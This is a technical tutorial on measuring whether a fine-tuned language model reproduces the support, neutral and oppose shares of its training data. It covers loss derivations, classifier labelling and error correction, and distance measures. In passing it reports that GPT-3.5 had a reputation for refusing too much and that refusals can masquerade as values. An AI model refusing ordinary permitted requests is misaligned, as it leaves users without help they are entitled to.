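# Measuring how closely a fine-tuned language model reproduces the stances in its training data

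## What is being compared, and what a perfect match would mean

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The most common kind of fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses pairs of prompts and responses and adjusts the model to give each response a high probability when it receives the matching prompt. People usually assemble these pairs to teach the model a skill or a manner, but some of the responses will touch on immigration, abortion or taxes, and together they lean one way or another, whether or not anybody planned it. If six in ten of the responses on a topic take one side, do about six in ten of the model's own answers take that side after training?

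A stance is the position that a text takes on a topic. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models' positions change during training, sorts responses into support, neutral and oppose. Other work uses the points of an ordered answer scale, from "a top priority" down to "should not be done". A stance distribution is the share of texts in a set that take each stance, and fidelity is how closely the model's stance distribution matches that of its fine-tuning dataset. Fidelity does not measure agreement with any human population or whether the model's behaviour is desirable. For example, a model fine-tuned on false health advice would have high fidelity if it repeated that advice.

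As a running example, suppose that 60% of a dataset's responses on a topic support, 20% are neutral and 20% oppose, written as (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). After fine-tuning on this dataset, model A has the distribution (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and model B has (0.40, 0.20, 0.40). Both are 20 percentage points short on support, but those points went to neutral in model A and to oppose in model B. Whether that makes B the worse match depends on the distance measure.

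### From probabilities to a measurement

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of "umbrella", which might consist of the tokens "um" and "brella". The probability of the word is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" given that "um" came before it. Multiplying in the same way over hundreds of tokens gives the probability of a whole response. To produce text, software draws tokens at random according to these probabilities. It often divides the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, which makes the probabilities more even if the temperature is above 1 and less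 even if it is below 1.

In principle, then, a model's stance distribution for a prompt is the total probability of all the responses that support, all that are neutral and all that oppose. Nobody can add up that many responses, so every measurement takes some shortcut. The steps are much the same whichever shortcut one takes:

1. Label the stances of the responses in the dataset.
2. Choose the prompts to put to the model.
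3. Obtain the model's stance distribution on those prompts.
4. Compute a distance between the two distributions.
5. Compare that distance with a baseline, such as the distance before fine-tuning.

Bhatia and colleagues show what the first three involve. They put 550 questions to each model, 50 on each of 11 topics, and drew five responses per question at a temperature of 0.7. A second model, GPT-4o, gave each response a probability of being support, neutral or oppose, and the researchers averaged these over responses and questions. They used a similar method to label examples that resembled their questions in two fine-tuning datasets. The examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, were 72.3% neutral, and those from Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, were 67% support. Fine-tuning moved the models toward the more common stance in each dataset.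 On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat raised its neutral probability by 0.38, while training it on Alpaca raised neutral by 0.01 and support by 0.15. The paper's two metrics don't measure how close the models came to their data, because they compare a model with earlier saved copies of itself and not with the dataset.

Measuring the baseline is the step that people most easily leave out. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments on survey questions that divide a liberal group from an opposing one. Before fine-tuning, the base model already gave the liberal group's position on 82% of the political questions held back for testing. If someone had fine-tuned that model on data with 80% liberal answers and then measured 82%, the match would have looked excellent even if the training had contributed nothing to it.

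### Why a match is the reference point for SFT

The loss, the number that training reduces, gives us a reason to expect a model to reproduce the proportions of answers in its training data rather than always give the most common one. In SFT, the loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response, and training lowers the average over all examples.

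Take a single prompt that occurs many times in the dataset, and let p(s) be the share of its responses with stance s. Let q(s) be the probability that the model responds with stance s. If every response has exactly one stance, its probability is q(s) multiplied by the probability of that particular wording among responses with that stance. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the average loss splits into a part for wording and a part for stance. The stance part is

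L(q) = −Σ p(s) ln q(s),

which is the cross-entropy of the two distributions. To see that it is lowest when q = p, use the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Put z = q(s)/p(s), and sum over the stances that occur in the data:

L(p) − L(q) = Σ p(s) ln [q(s)/p(s)] ≤ Σ p(s) [q(s)/p(s) − 1] = Σ q(s) − Σ p(s) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the p(s) add up to 1 and the q(s) to at most 1. So L(p) is never larger than L(q), and equals it only if q(s) = p(s) for every stance. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

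In the running example, the loss at a perfect match is 0.950. It can't go lower because the responses vary. Models A and B have the same loss, 1.055, because the data contain equal numbers of neutral and opposing responses. A model that nearly always supports, with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), has a loss of 1.854. Always giving the majority answer would maximise the share of correct guesses, but its loss is much higher than that of A or B.

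Jo used almost exactly this loss to fine-tune a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The target for each question was the percentage of survey respondents who chose each option. Fine-tuning reduced the average distance between model and survey from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions left out of training. This is still well short of a perfect match, which would be a distance of 0.

None of this applies to preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses or on rewards. Those methods use a different loss, and matching the proportions in the data does not necessarily minimise it.

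### What breaks the result in practice

The proof takes one prompt, allows any q, and assumes that training reaches the minimum. Real fine-tuning stops after a few passes through the data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which mixed the survey answers of two opposed groups in known proportions, used three passes. A model whose training stops early can end up partway between its starting point and that minimum. This may matter less than one would think, because in the WildChat run that Bhatia and colleagues describe, the neutral share on immigration came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps.

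A deeper trouble is that most prompts in a fine-tuning set appear only once. If a prompt occurs once, with a supporting response, then p for that prompt is (1, 0, 0), and the loss is lowest when the model gives that one response with certainty. The 60/20/20 split exists only across prompts, and the model can pick it up only by treating similar prompts alike. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, use the phrase in their title for this situation, in which chance decides which of several valid answers the training set happens to contain. They show that for N prompts with K responses each, the variance of the measured loss is

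V₁/N + V₂/(NK),

where V₁ is the variance between prompts and V₂ the average variance between responses to one prompt. More responses per prompt shrink only the second term. More prompts shrink both, but they usually cost more to collect.

Rewordings of a question can partly substitute for repeated answers to it. Amin and colleagues tested this on general tasks, using a loss that measures the whole response, not only its stance. Training on one prompt and one response per item gave a loss of 1.691 on unseen responses. Using four responses to the same prompt lowered it to 1.622, and using four rewordings, each with a different response, lowered it to 1.616. They conclude that rewordings help when they come with distinct answers, but four rewordings with near-identical responses still reached 1.630. Most of the gain therefore came from having four times as many examples, and the variety of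 the answers accounts for about a fifth of it.

Overfitting is also harmful when each prompt has a single response, because a model trained for long can keep lowering its loss by memorising the responses, which narrows its distribution for each prompt. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a problem may have many valid solutions. *TMS* (2026) reports that SFT raised the rate of correct first attempts on a set of maths problems but sharply reduced the variety of final answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) confirms a similar earlier finding that the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt keeps rising, while the share it solves at least once in several attempts soon starts to fall. That stances narrow in the same way is an inference from these results. Jo's figures suggest that the format of the data matters a good deal, because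 when the target was the whole distribution, the distance was almost the same on the training questions (0.12) as on new ones (0.13).

Another assumption is that q can be set freely for each prompt. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one subject changes its answers on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Even a set they wrote to be balanced moved the model to the right. A model's stance on criminal justice may therefore come partly from examples that never mention it, and labelling the dataset by topic will not show this.

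*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports stranger results that are harder to interpret. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single value in eight of nine political questions. After fine-tuning on sports preferences, its answers spread out and on some questions moved several points along the scale. But the "southern" and "coastal" versions ended up with similar distributions, so fine-tuning seems to have made the answers less concentrated in general rather than shifted them toward either region's politics.

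### One prompt or a whole topic

The proof was about the distribution for one prompt, but the running example describes the distribution for a topic. A model can match one of these and miss the other entirely.

Two hypothetical datasets about nuclear power have the same prompts and no neutral responses. In both, 60% of the examples ask what the country would gain from more reactors, and 40% ask what could go wrong. In the first dataset, each prompt appears many times, with supporting responses 60% of the time and opposing responses 40% of the time. In the second, every question about gains has a supporting response and every question about dangers has an opposing one. The model being compared with them supports nuclear power with probability 0.60, whatever the wording of the prompt.

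| Support / oppose (%) | First dataset | Second dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about gains | 60 / 40 | 100 / 0 | 60 / 40 |
| Prompts about dangers | 60 / 40 | 0 / 100 | 60 / 40 |
| Whole topic | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

The model matches the first dataset perfectly, but on the second it has the right total and is wrong on every prompt. This difference is reflected in how far the SFT loss is from its minimum. The stance part of the loss is 0.673 on both datasets, and the lowest possible value is 0.673 for the first and 0 for the second.

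It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and find an error in a model that matches its data exactly. A topic-level share is a weighted average, Σ w(x) q(s|x), where w(x) is the weight of prompt x and q(s|x) is the probability of stance s on that prompt. The choice of prompts determines the weights. Suppose a model has learned the second dataset exactly, and an evaluator asks it equal numbers of questions about gains and about dangers. Its answers will split 50/50, so it will appear to be 10 points off.

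Published studies use different levels. Bhatia and colleagues average over all the prompts on a topic, while Jo defines the distance separately for each prompt. Liu and colleagues set their mixture over the whole corpus, with 25 rewordings of every question. If they assigned the answers at random, a corpus at 60% would contain many questions at 50% or 70%, so the overall figure would be only roughly the right target for any one question.

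Averages can also hide a complete lack of variation in the answers to each prompt. One common way to imitate a survey is to describe an invented respondent in the prompt, ask the question, and pool the answers over many such respondents. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that in 57 of 100 combinations of respondent and question, the answer was the same in all 50 calls. The pooled result might still resemble a divided public, but the division would come largely from the descriptions in the prompts.

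A strict prompt-level comparison is impossible for most fine-tuning sets, because a prompt with only one response has no distribution worth comparing. An evaluator can still group prompts by wording, with questions about gains in one group and questions about dangers in another, and compare the model with the data within each group. In the nuclear example, that would be enough to identify the model that ignores wording.

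## Estimating the stance distribution of a fine-tuning dataset

Fine-tuning datasets don't come with stance labels, and most of their examples are about topics such as code, recipes or homework. To estimate a dataset's stance distribution on immigration, researchers have to find the relevant examples and decide which stance each one expresses. Bhatia and colleagues did this for WildChat and Alpaca. Almost every step of their procedure involved a choice that could have changed the result.

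### From questions to a dataset profile

The researchers started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 value-related prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. GPT-4o reworded the prompts as plain questions. An embedding model turned each question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar content, and a clustering program used these lists to sort the questions into 22 groups. The researchers chose the 11 groups in which people's values plainly conflict, such as abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o screened out questions without a real conflict of values, and the researchers randomly drew 50 of the remaining questions from each group to get the 550 questions.

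Next, the researchers retrieved training examples relevant to these topics. An evaluator can use embeddings for this step too, by keeping every example whose cosine similarity to at least one of the questions is above some threshold. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

GPT-4o then received each example with the name of the topic and three lettered options, for support, neutral and oppose. The neutral option covered text that takes neither side or avoids taking a position. The method applies softmax to the log-probabilities of the three letters alone, instead of recording only the most likely letter. If the letters have probabilities of 0.72, 0.06 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.20 falls on other tokens, the stance distribution for that text is (0.90, 0.075, 0.025). The average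 over the examples is the dataset's profile, which was mostly neutral (72.3%) for WildChat and mostly supportive for Alpaca.

The stance is measured toward the topic, not toward the claim in the question. If a question asks whether to stop immigration and the response says yes, the response counts as opposing immigration. This works well for immigration, but for some other topics it isn't obvious what counts as support. For one of them, GPT-4o received only the phrase "family and relationship values". When the researchers later generated synthetic data on this topic, they defined support as favouring inclusive and non-traditional families. A defence of traditional marriage is opposition by that definition, but a classifier given only the phrase could easily label it support. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on text classification in social science, argues that neither a more accurate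 classifier nor a later statistical correction can remove errors caused by how a category is defined.

### What happened to the models

All four base models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, generally moved toward these profiles. The researchers attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which generated its responses and had a reputation for refusing too much.

The paper doesn't report the distance between a dataset's profile and a model's, and that distance can't be calculated from the changes in the models alone. The Llama model's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, so its final share could be anywhere between 0.38 and 1, which could be below or above WildChat's 72.3%. The paper plots the models' shares over the course of training, but measuring fidelity would require comparing the final share on immigration with the dataset's share on immigration, and the 72.3% covers all topics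 together.

After SFT, the researchers continued training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. PPO trains a model on scores from a separate reward model and penalises it for moving far from the starting model. DPO trains on the pairs directly, using the starting model as a reference, and SimPO is a variant of DPO without that reference. With two popular public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the stances barely changed under any of these methods, probably because the preferred and rejected responses mostly take the same stance and differ in style or length.

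To test this, the researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They always labeled the supporting response as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing response in the other. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the Llama model they had first trained on WildChat.

| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, oppose preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, oppose preferred |
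|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT, and that DPO moves a model only partway if the preferred stance was initially rare. Their figures support this less consistently than the text implies. On abortion, DPO raised opposition by 0.90, so opposition must have become the dominant stance. PPO also moved the Alpaca-trained models substantially, for example raising opposition to immigration by 0.37. That number may be wrong, because the paper prints identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, and at least one of the two sets is presumably a copying error.

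The synthetic data also show that a simple count of stances is the wrong summary for preference data. In both sets of runs, half of the responses supported and half opposed, but DPO moved the models in opposite directions depending on which responses were preferred. For such data, an evaluator has to estimate separate stance distributions for the preferred and rejected responses.

### Which examples count, and how much

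Lowering the similarity threshold lets in examples that mention a topic without discussing it. Suppose 1,000 examples discuss the topic and have the distribution of the running example, (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). A looser threshold adds 500 examples that only mention it, and the classifier labels them all neutral. The profile becomes (0.40, 0.47, 0.13), which is much closer to model A's than to the original dataset's. Since nobody knows the right threshold in advance, it makes sense to compute the profile at several thresholds and read some examples near the cut-off.

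Retrieval probably doesn't favour one side of a debate by much. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), removing the verb that expresses a stance from a search instruction changed similarity scores by only 0.036 in one test of the Qwen embedding model without further training. This low sensitivity to stance is a weakness in a search engine for arguments, but it helps here because the embeddings find texts on a topic more or less regardless of their position. Training the embedding models to be more sensitive to stance made them worse at keeping to the topic.

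Training examples can change a model's stance on a topic they never mention, as the economics experiment in the previous section showed, and retrieval by topic misses these examples. A study of the open model Olmo 3, *where do llm values come from*, tried to predict from the data alone how a model's values would change. Training on buggy code weakened some safety-related values. Text embeddings of the dataset did not usefully predict this change, because the prompts looked like ordinary coding questions. A method based on the model's internal activations predicted it moderately well.

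Another choice is whether to count examples or tokens. Suppose the supporting and opposing responses in the running example have 200 tokens each, and the neutral ones have only 50 because many are short refusals. Counting tokens would change the profile from (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) to (0.706, 0.059, 0.235).

For SFT, counting examples is usually right. As derived in the previous section, the loss for a response splits into a part for its stance and a part for its wording. A longer response adds terms only to the wording part, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the shares counted by example. This changes if the training software divides the loss of each response by its length. A 50-token response then has four times the weight of a 200-token response, and the loss is lowest at (0.375, 0.50, 0.125), where an ideal learner would be neutral half the time. It is therefore worth checking how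 the software computes the loss before deciding what counts as a match.

The evaluation uses 50 questions on every topic, but a dataset may contain far more examples about family life than about the death penalty. If an evaluator pools all the retrieved examples, the profile mostly reflects the common topics. Computing a profile for each topic and then averaging them gives every topic equal weight, as in the model's evaluation.

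### Probabilities or single labels

An evaluator can average the classifier's probabilities (soft labels), as in the procedure above, or give each text its most probable label and count the labels (hard labels). The results can differ a lot. If the classifier gives every text the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), soft labels produce that same profile, while hard labels produce (1, 0, 0).

Soft labels are better if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that human readers judge about 60% of the texts with a 0.60 probability of support to be supportive. They can still make comparisons misleading. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which studies models that infer people's demographic group from their names, predicts that probability-weighted labels will understate differences between groups. It predicts that hard labels will err in a direction that depends on the classifier's mistakes. If the same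 is true of stances, soft labels will tend to make a model look more like its dataset than it is.

Averaging probabilities for the model but counting hard labels for the dataset would be worse than using either method for both, because part of any difference between model and dataset would come from the choice of method. Bhatia and colleagues may have done this. They average probabilities for the models but describe the dataset figures as the percentage of examples "classified as neutral" or supportive, which seems to be a count of hard labels.

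### Refusals and balanced answers

In the retrieved WildChat data, 72% of examples are neutral, a category that includes both refusals and balanced answers. Bhatia and colleagues took a random sample of 500 neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. If this holds for all the neutral examples, about 45% of the retrieved data are refusals and about 27% are balanced answers. If refusals are excluded, about 50% of the remaining responses, which all engage with the question, are neutral.

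This can hide a large mismatch. A model that gives balanced answers 72.3% of the time and never refuses would match WildChat's neutral share exactly, even though refusals are the most common kind of response in the data.

*The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025), a study of how chatbots change their stances during a conversation, separates "balanced" responses from "unclear" ones. Its "unclear" category includes off-topic responses, so it would mix refusals with irrelevant text. A fifth category for refusals would not record the stance of those that take a side. For example, a model may refuse to write a speech against immigration and explain that such speeches harm immigrants. It seems better to record refusal separately, as a yes-or-no label next to the stance.

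Refusals also affect measurements of the model. The Olmo study, *where do llm values come from*, examined an existing test that ranks models' values by their answers to questions in which two values conflict. For many models, a value's rank correlated strongly with how often the responses that best expressed it were refusals, so much of what looked like a set of values could have been a general tendency to refuse or comply. Using new questions that were unlikely to provoke refusals weakened the correlation but didn't remove it.

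### Conversations on one side, responses on the other

GPT-4o judged the stance of the response when evaluating the models, but its instructions for the datasets were to judge the stance of the conversation, which includes what the user wrote. If a user complains at length about immigration and the assistant replies with a neutral summary of the law, the conversation as a whole may well count as opposed. The correct label is neutral, however, because in SFT as the paper describes it, the model learns to produce the response and not the user's message.

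The fix is to judge only the response and use the rest of the conversation to understand it. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave their classifiers this kind of instruction in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, showing them the whole conversation but having them label only the last message. If a training conversation has several assistant messages, each one would need its own label.

Differences in length cause a similar problem. The researchers stopped the models' responses at 256 tokens, while training examples could have up to 2,048. Many chatbot answers give the arguments on both sides first and end with a verdict. If the limit cuts off the verdict, the response looks neutral, even if the model has learned to end its answers as the data does. An evaluator can avoid this by letting the model finish, or by cutting the training responses at the same length before labelling them.

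### How often the classifier is wrong

Bhatia and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels for 100 responses by hand and found them consistent with human judgment. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 model responses. The two classifiers chose the same label in 93.38% of cases, and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between their probabilities was 0.07 (identical distributions have a divergence of 0). This agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on the choice of GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, since two language models can make the same mistakes.

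Even a modest labeling error rate can substantially distort an estimated stance distribution. If 8% of the WildChat labels were wrong and all the errors were partisan texts labeled neutral, the true neutral share would be about 64% instead of 72.3%. If all the errors were neutral texts labeled partisan, it would be about 80%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out.

On other kinds of text, classifiers can disagree with human labels far more often than that. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 agreed with the human label on 78.5% of 3,006 English texts, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 74.8%. Chatbot responses may be easier to label than those texts because they tend to be more explicit. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on a second test set, which consisted of Chinese conversations. Only 35 confused support with opposition, and the other 620 involved the neutral category.

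The boundary of neutral is therefore the main difficulty, and some evidence suggests that classifiers label too many texts as neutral. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models on tweets about abortion. Human annotators labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, but the models labelled only 27.9% to 43.9% that way, mostly because they labelled opposing tweets as neutral. The models were fairly weak and the paper limits its claim to this one task, but the direction of the error is a reason to be suspicious of any large neutral share.

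### Correcting the shares

If we know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true shares from the recorded ones. The mistakes go in a table called a confusion matrix, which researchers estimate by comparing the classifier's labels with human labels on a sample. Here is an invented one for a classifier that is too fond of neutral:

| True stance | Labelled support | Labelled neutral | Labelled oppose |
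|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Neutral | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Oppose | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Suppose this classifier labels the dataset in the running example and records (0.49, 0.34, 0.17). Let n be the true neutral share. The classifier labels 90% of the neutral texts and 20% of all the others as neutral, so

0.34 = 0.90n + 0.20(1 − n) = 0.20 + 0.70n,

which gives n = 0.20. The recorded support consists of 80% of the true support plus 5% of the neutral texts, so the true support is (0.49 − 0.05 × 0.20)/0.80 = 0.60. In the same way, the true opposition is (0.17 − 0.01)/0.80 = 0.20. This recovers the dataset's actual distribution, (0.60, 0.20, 0.20).

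In general, the recorded distribution r and the true distribution t are related by r = Ct, where the entry in row i and column j of the matrix C is the probability that a text with true stance j gets label i. The correction is therefore t = C⁻¹r. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) traces the practical use of this method to at least the 1960s. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes a version for soft labels, which uses average probabilities in place of counts in both r and C.

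The correction requires C to be invertible, and it becomes unstable when C is nearly singular. In the neutral equation above, the divisor is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, because the classifier labels 90% of neutral texts and 20% of other texts as neutral. An error of 1 percentage point in the recorded share becomes an error of about 1.4 points in the corrected share. With a poor classifier whose divisor is 0.20, it would become 5 points.

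The correction also assumes that the error rates from the hand-labelled sample apply to the texts being measured. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which used the correction to track stances on the Israel-Gaza war on Reddit, warns that shifts in topic or rhetoric over time could break this assumption. Sometimes a negative corrected share makes the failure obvious. The classifier above labels at least 20% of any set of texts neutral, so if it labelled only 15% neutral, the formula would give a neutral share of −7%. Something similar would happen with the classifier that *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used on OLMo 2's training data, because it labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles left-leaning but at most 5.2% of the documents in any dataset. Software can force the result into the range from 0 to 1, but labelling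 a new sample by hand is more sensible.

### When errors cancel

It is tempting to skip the correction and argue that the same classifier labels both the dataset and the model, so its errors cancel. They do cancel if the two true distributions are identical and the error rates are the same on both sides, because the recorded distributions are then identical as well. If the true distributions differ, the errors distort the difference:

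| | True distribution | Recorded distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.49, 0.34, 0.17) |
| Model A | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | (0.34, 0.48, 0.18) |
| Model B | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) | (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) |

Both models are actually 20 points short on support, but the classifier's errors make A appear 15 points short and B 16. The effect is slightly stronger for A because the classifier confuses support with neutral more often than with oppose. Errors that are the same for the training data and the model's outputs can reduce the total difference between the two distributions but can't increase it, so an uncorrected comparison makes the model look more faithful than it is. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes the same effect in estimates of racial gaps, where a common method of guessing people's race shrinks the gaps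 because its errors make the groups look more alike.

If the classifier's error rates differ between the training data and the model's responses, even a perfect match can look like a failure. Suppose that a model has learned (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) exactly and writes so plainly that the classifier makes no mistakes on its responses, but the classifier still makes the errors in the matrix on the messier training data. The model then appears to support 11 percentage points too often and to be neutral 14 percentage points too rarely. Labelling conversations in the training data but responses from the model makes such a difference in error rates more likely.

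Using one confusion matrix to correct both sides doesn't solve this and can make it worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. On biology questions, one judge distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for another. In one comparison, correcting both models with the same error rates made the more accurate model appear clearly less accurate. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in error rates, the shared correction gave worse results than no correction.

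The safest approach is therefore to label two samples by hand, one from the dataset and one from the model's responses, and to correct each side with its own sample. This also allows a simpler correction that doesn't need a matrix. The corrected estimate is the hand-labelled neutral share of the sample, plus the classifier's neutral share in the full set, minus the classifier's neutral share in the sample. If people label 22% of the sample neutral, and the classifier labels 37% of the sample and 34% of the full set neutral, the estimate is 0.22 + (0.34 − 0.37) = 0.19. A refined version of this method remained reliable in Fiedler's simulations even when the classifier was poor.

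## Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Once an evaluator has a stance distribution for the dataset and another for the model, the difference between them still has to become a number. The simplest way is to count the misplaced points. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|.

Model A differs from the dataset by 0.20 on support, 0.20 on neutral and 0 on oppose, so its total variation distance is half of 0.40, or 0.20. The sum is halved because it counts both the excess in some stances and the equal shortfall in others. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no stance in common. A distance of 0.20 means that at least 20 of every 100 model responses would have to change stance to match the dataset's shares.

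The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares by their ratios:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/q(s)].

If p is the dataset and q the model, this is the amount by which the stance part of the SFT loss exceeds its minimum. For model A it is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.105,

which is the gap between the losses of 1.055 and 0.950 in the first section. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.105 nats is 0.151 bits. The KL divergence has no upper limit and is not symmetric: KL(q‖p) for the same two distributions is 0.115 nats.

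### When the model never takes a stance

Suppose a model C never expresses opposition, so its distribution is (0.80, 0.20, 0). The term for opposition is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0), which is infinite and makes the whole KL divergence infinite. The divergence would also be infinite if opposition made up only 1% of the dataset.

An infinite KL divergence would be correct for a model that gave opposing responses a probability of exactly zero, because its loss on them would be infinite. But the softmax never produces an exact zero, and the zero nearly always comes from counting a limited number of sampled responses. A model that opposes 20% of the time will produce no opposing response in five draws about a third of the time, and the estimated divergence is then infinite although the true one may be tiny. People commonly replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends heavily on which number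 they choose. For model C, one in a thousand gives a divergence of 0.89 nats and one in a million gives 2.27.

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a class of measures without this problem. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the midpoint m = ½(p + q) and averages the two results:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The midpoint gives each stance at least half its share in p and at least half its share in q, so no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, and the JSD can't exceed ln 2 (0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit). It reaches that limit when the two distributions have no stance in common. The JSD is also symmetric, which is convenient when neither distribution is the obvious reference.

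For the dataset and model A, the midpoint is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the calculation goes as follows:

- KL(p‖m) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.0283
- KL(q‖m) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.0258
- JSD = ½ (0.0283 + 0.0258) = 0.0271 nats, or 0.039 bits

For model B the midpoint is (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). The same terms appear in a different order and the result is the same.

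| | Possible range | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL(dataset‖model), nats | 0 to infinity | 0.105 | 0.105 | infinite |
| JSD, nats | 0 to 0.693 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.076 |
| JSD, bits | 0 to 1 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.110 |

A value of 0.039 bits is hard to interpret intuitively. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, from the documentation of the software library dit, explains the measure using two urns of coloured balls, and the same approach works for stances. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the dataset and model A, draws one response from the chosen source, and tells you only its stance. Before you hear the stance, your uncertainty about the source is 1 bit. Hearing it reduces that uncertainty by 0.039 bits on average, so a single response reveals very little about its source. Total variation determines how often you can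 guess the source correctly. If you always guess the more likely source given the stance, you are right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% here, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

### Why models A and B tie

Most people would say that B made the worse mistake, since it turned support into opposition where A turned it into neutrality. All three measures nevertheless give A and B the same distance. The reason is the form of the formulas. Corander, Remes and colleagues (2022), in *Non-parametric Likelihood-free Inference with Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, treat JSD as a φ-divergence, a measure of the form

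Σ q(s) φ(p(s)/q(s)),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Total variation and KL have this form too. Each term involves the two shares of one stance and nothing else, so the total stays the same if we swap the names of two stances in both distributions. Swapping neutral and oppose turns model A into model B. It leaves the dataset as it was, because both of those shares are 0.20. Every φ-divergence must therefore give A and B the same value.

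If the dataset has unequal neutral and opposing shares, JSD no longer gives a tie, but it
penalises a shift to the rarer of those two stances more, wherever that stance lies on the scale. Take a dataset of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and again move 20 points away from support. Moving them to neutral gives a JSD of 0.023 nats and moving them to oppose gives 0.036, which is the ranking we wanted. With a dataset of (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), the two values swap, and the model that drifted to neutral is ranked as the worse match. Only a measure that includes the order of the stances, such as the Wasserstein distance, can separate A from B by how far the stances moved along the scale.

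### Rare stances

Suppose that few responses in a dataset oppose, so that its distribution is (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), and that three models each misplace 5 points.

| What changes | Model's distribution | Total variation | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral falls, support rises | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.0014 |
| Support falls, opposition doubles | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.05 | 0.0048 |
| Opposition disappears, support rises | (0.60, 0.40, 0) | 0.05 | 0.0179 |

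Total variation is the same in every row. JSD is more than three times as large when opposition doubles as when the points move between the two common stances, and 13 times as large when opposition disappears. An approximation for small differences shows why:

JSD ≈ ⅛ Σ (p(s) − q(s))²/m(s).

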